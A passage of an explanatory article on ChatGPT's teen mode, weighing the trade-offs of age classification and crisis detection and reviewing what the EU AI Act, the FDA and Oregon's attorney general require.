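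The institute also tested whether ChatGPT would move a teenager who had registered as an adult to teen mode. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. Some prompts said the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and may need up to two weeks to switch an account, during which users get some extra protection, though less than in teen mode. So the test may have ended too early to see a switch. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, argues on the institute's behalf that even seven days is a long time for a child to go without the protections.

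A stricter system would catch more teenagers but also restrict more adults. Suppose a looser threshold for flagging users as teenagers on the general chatbot catches 97% of teenagers but flags 15% of adults. Per 100,000 users, it would protect 700 more teenagers and restrict 9,000 more adults, or about thirteen adults for each teenager. The change is worthwhile if missing a teenager does more than about thirteen times as much harm as restricting an adult.

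The harm to a wrongly flagged adult is usually modest. They lose some roleplay and frank content until they pass a check by an outside company, Persona, which may ask for a live selfie or a government ID. OpenAI says it never receives these and that Persona deletes them within seven days. The restrictions may last for adults who have no suitable ID or don't want to send a photograph of their face. OpenAI calls ID checks a privacy compromise for adults but considers them worthwhile.

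The harm of mistaking a teenager for an adult depends on how much the adult version differs from teen mode. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI had planned an "adult mode", which its council of mental health experts opposed unanimously, partly out of fear that minors would get in. The company later delayed it. Adding sexual content to the adult version would make each of these errors more harmful, even if the classifier stayed the same. If teen mode were barely safer than the adult version, classifying users correctly would achieve little. Common Sense Media compared teen accounts before and after the launch, so its results don't show how much safer a teenager is in teen mode than in the adult version.

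Sorting errors also weaken any minimum catch rate. If teen mode detected 95% of crises, the adult version detected only 74%, and 10% of teenagers were in the adult version, the service as a whole would detect 92.9% of teenagers' crises. To bring that figure up to 95%, teen mode would have to detect 97.3%. It would be simpler to apply the minimum to everyone wherever a false alarm does little harm, such as showing an adult a helpline number. Suicidal adults need that number too. OpenAI could then reserve the age estimate for measures that would burden adults or make no sense for them, such as limits on roleplay.

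### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify what share of crises a chatbot must detect. It does require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or sort emergency patients, to consider the people those systems serve. Four of its articles are relevant.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Developer | Test against limits fixed in advance and suited to the purpose; consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups |
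| 10, data | Developer | Use data with suitable statistical properties for the people and the setting the system is meant for |
| 13, instructions | Developer | Tell operators, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups |
| 27, impact on rights | Public bodies and some private operators | Before first use, identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face |

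These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The Act leaves developers largely free to set different limits for different populations. Article 9 requires the limits to suit the system's purpose and the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it gives no figures. A developer could justify a 99% minimum for a youth service and 90% for a general one. It could also accept a higher failure rate for one group if it could defend the remaining risk, although anti-discrimination laws would still apply. Article 13 is the weakest of the four for this purpose, because a developer could use the words "where appropriate" to argue that results for each group are unnecessary.

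All four articles exclude most teenagers' conversations with a general chatbot, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary conversation. The list does include a school's use of AI to grade its pupils. The Act separately bans any AI system that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, but this ban is aimed at manipulation that causes significant harm and would be hard to apply to a missed referral.

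### What US regulators ask for

The FDA regulates medical devices, including sepsis alerts and X-ray software, but not general chatbots as such. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers test on data that represent the intended patients and report results for subgroups, for instance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The draft has not been finalized, but final guidance from 2017 already asks manufacturers to report results by age, race and ethnicity in clinical studies of devices. Neither document is legally binding.

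The AI draft sets no minimum performance for any subgroup, so the FDA can accept different error rates for different patients if the benefits outweigh the risks. The draft for pulse oximeters does limit the difference in average error between skin-tone groups. A manufacturer can also label its software for adults only. The FDA will then not normally expect results for teenagers, but a hospital may still use the software on a 16-year-old, for whom nobody has set an error limit.

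Oregon has taken a different route with chatbots. In November 2026 its attorney general announced a $2.035 billion legal action against OpenAI, accusing it of endangering children and lying to parents about safety (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). A court could rule on the second accusation by comparing the product with what OpenAI told parents, without deciding what catch rate teenagers need. If that were the only test, a company could avoid liability by promising less, without making its chatbot any better at recognising a child in crisis.
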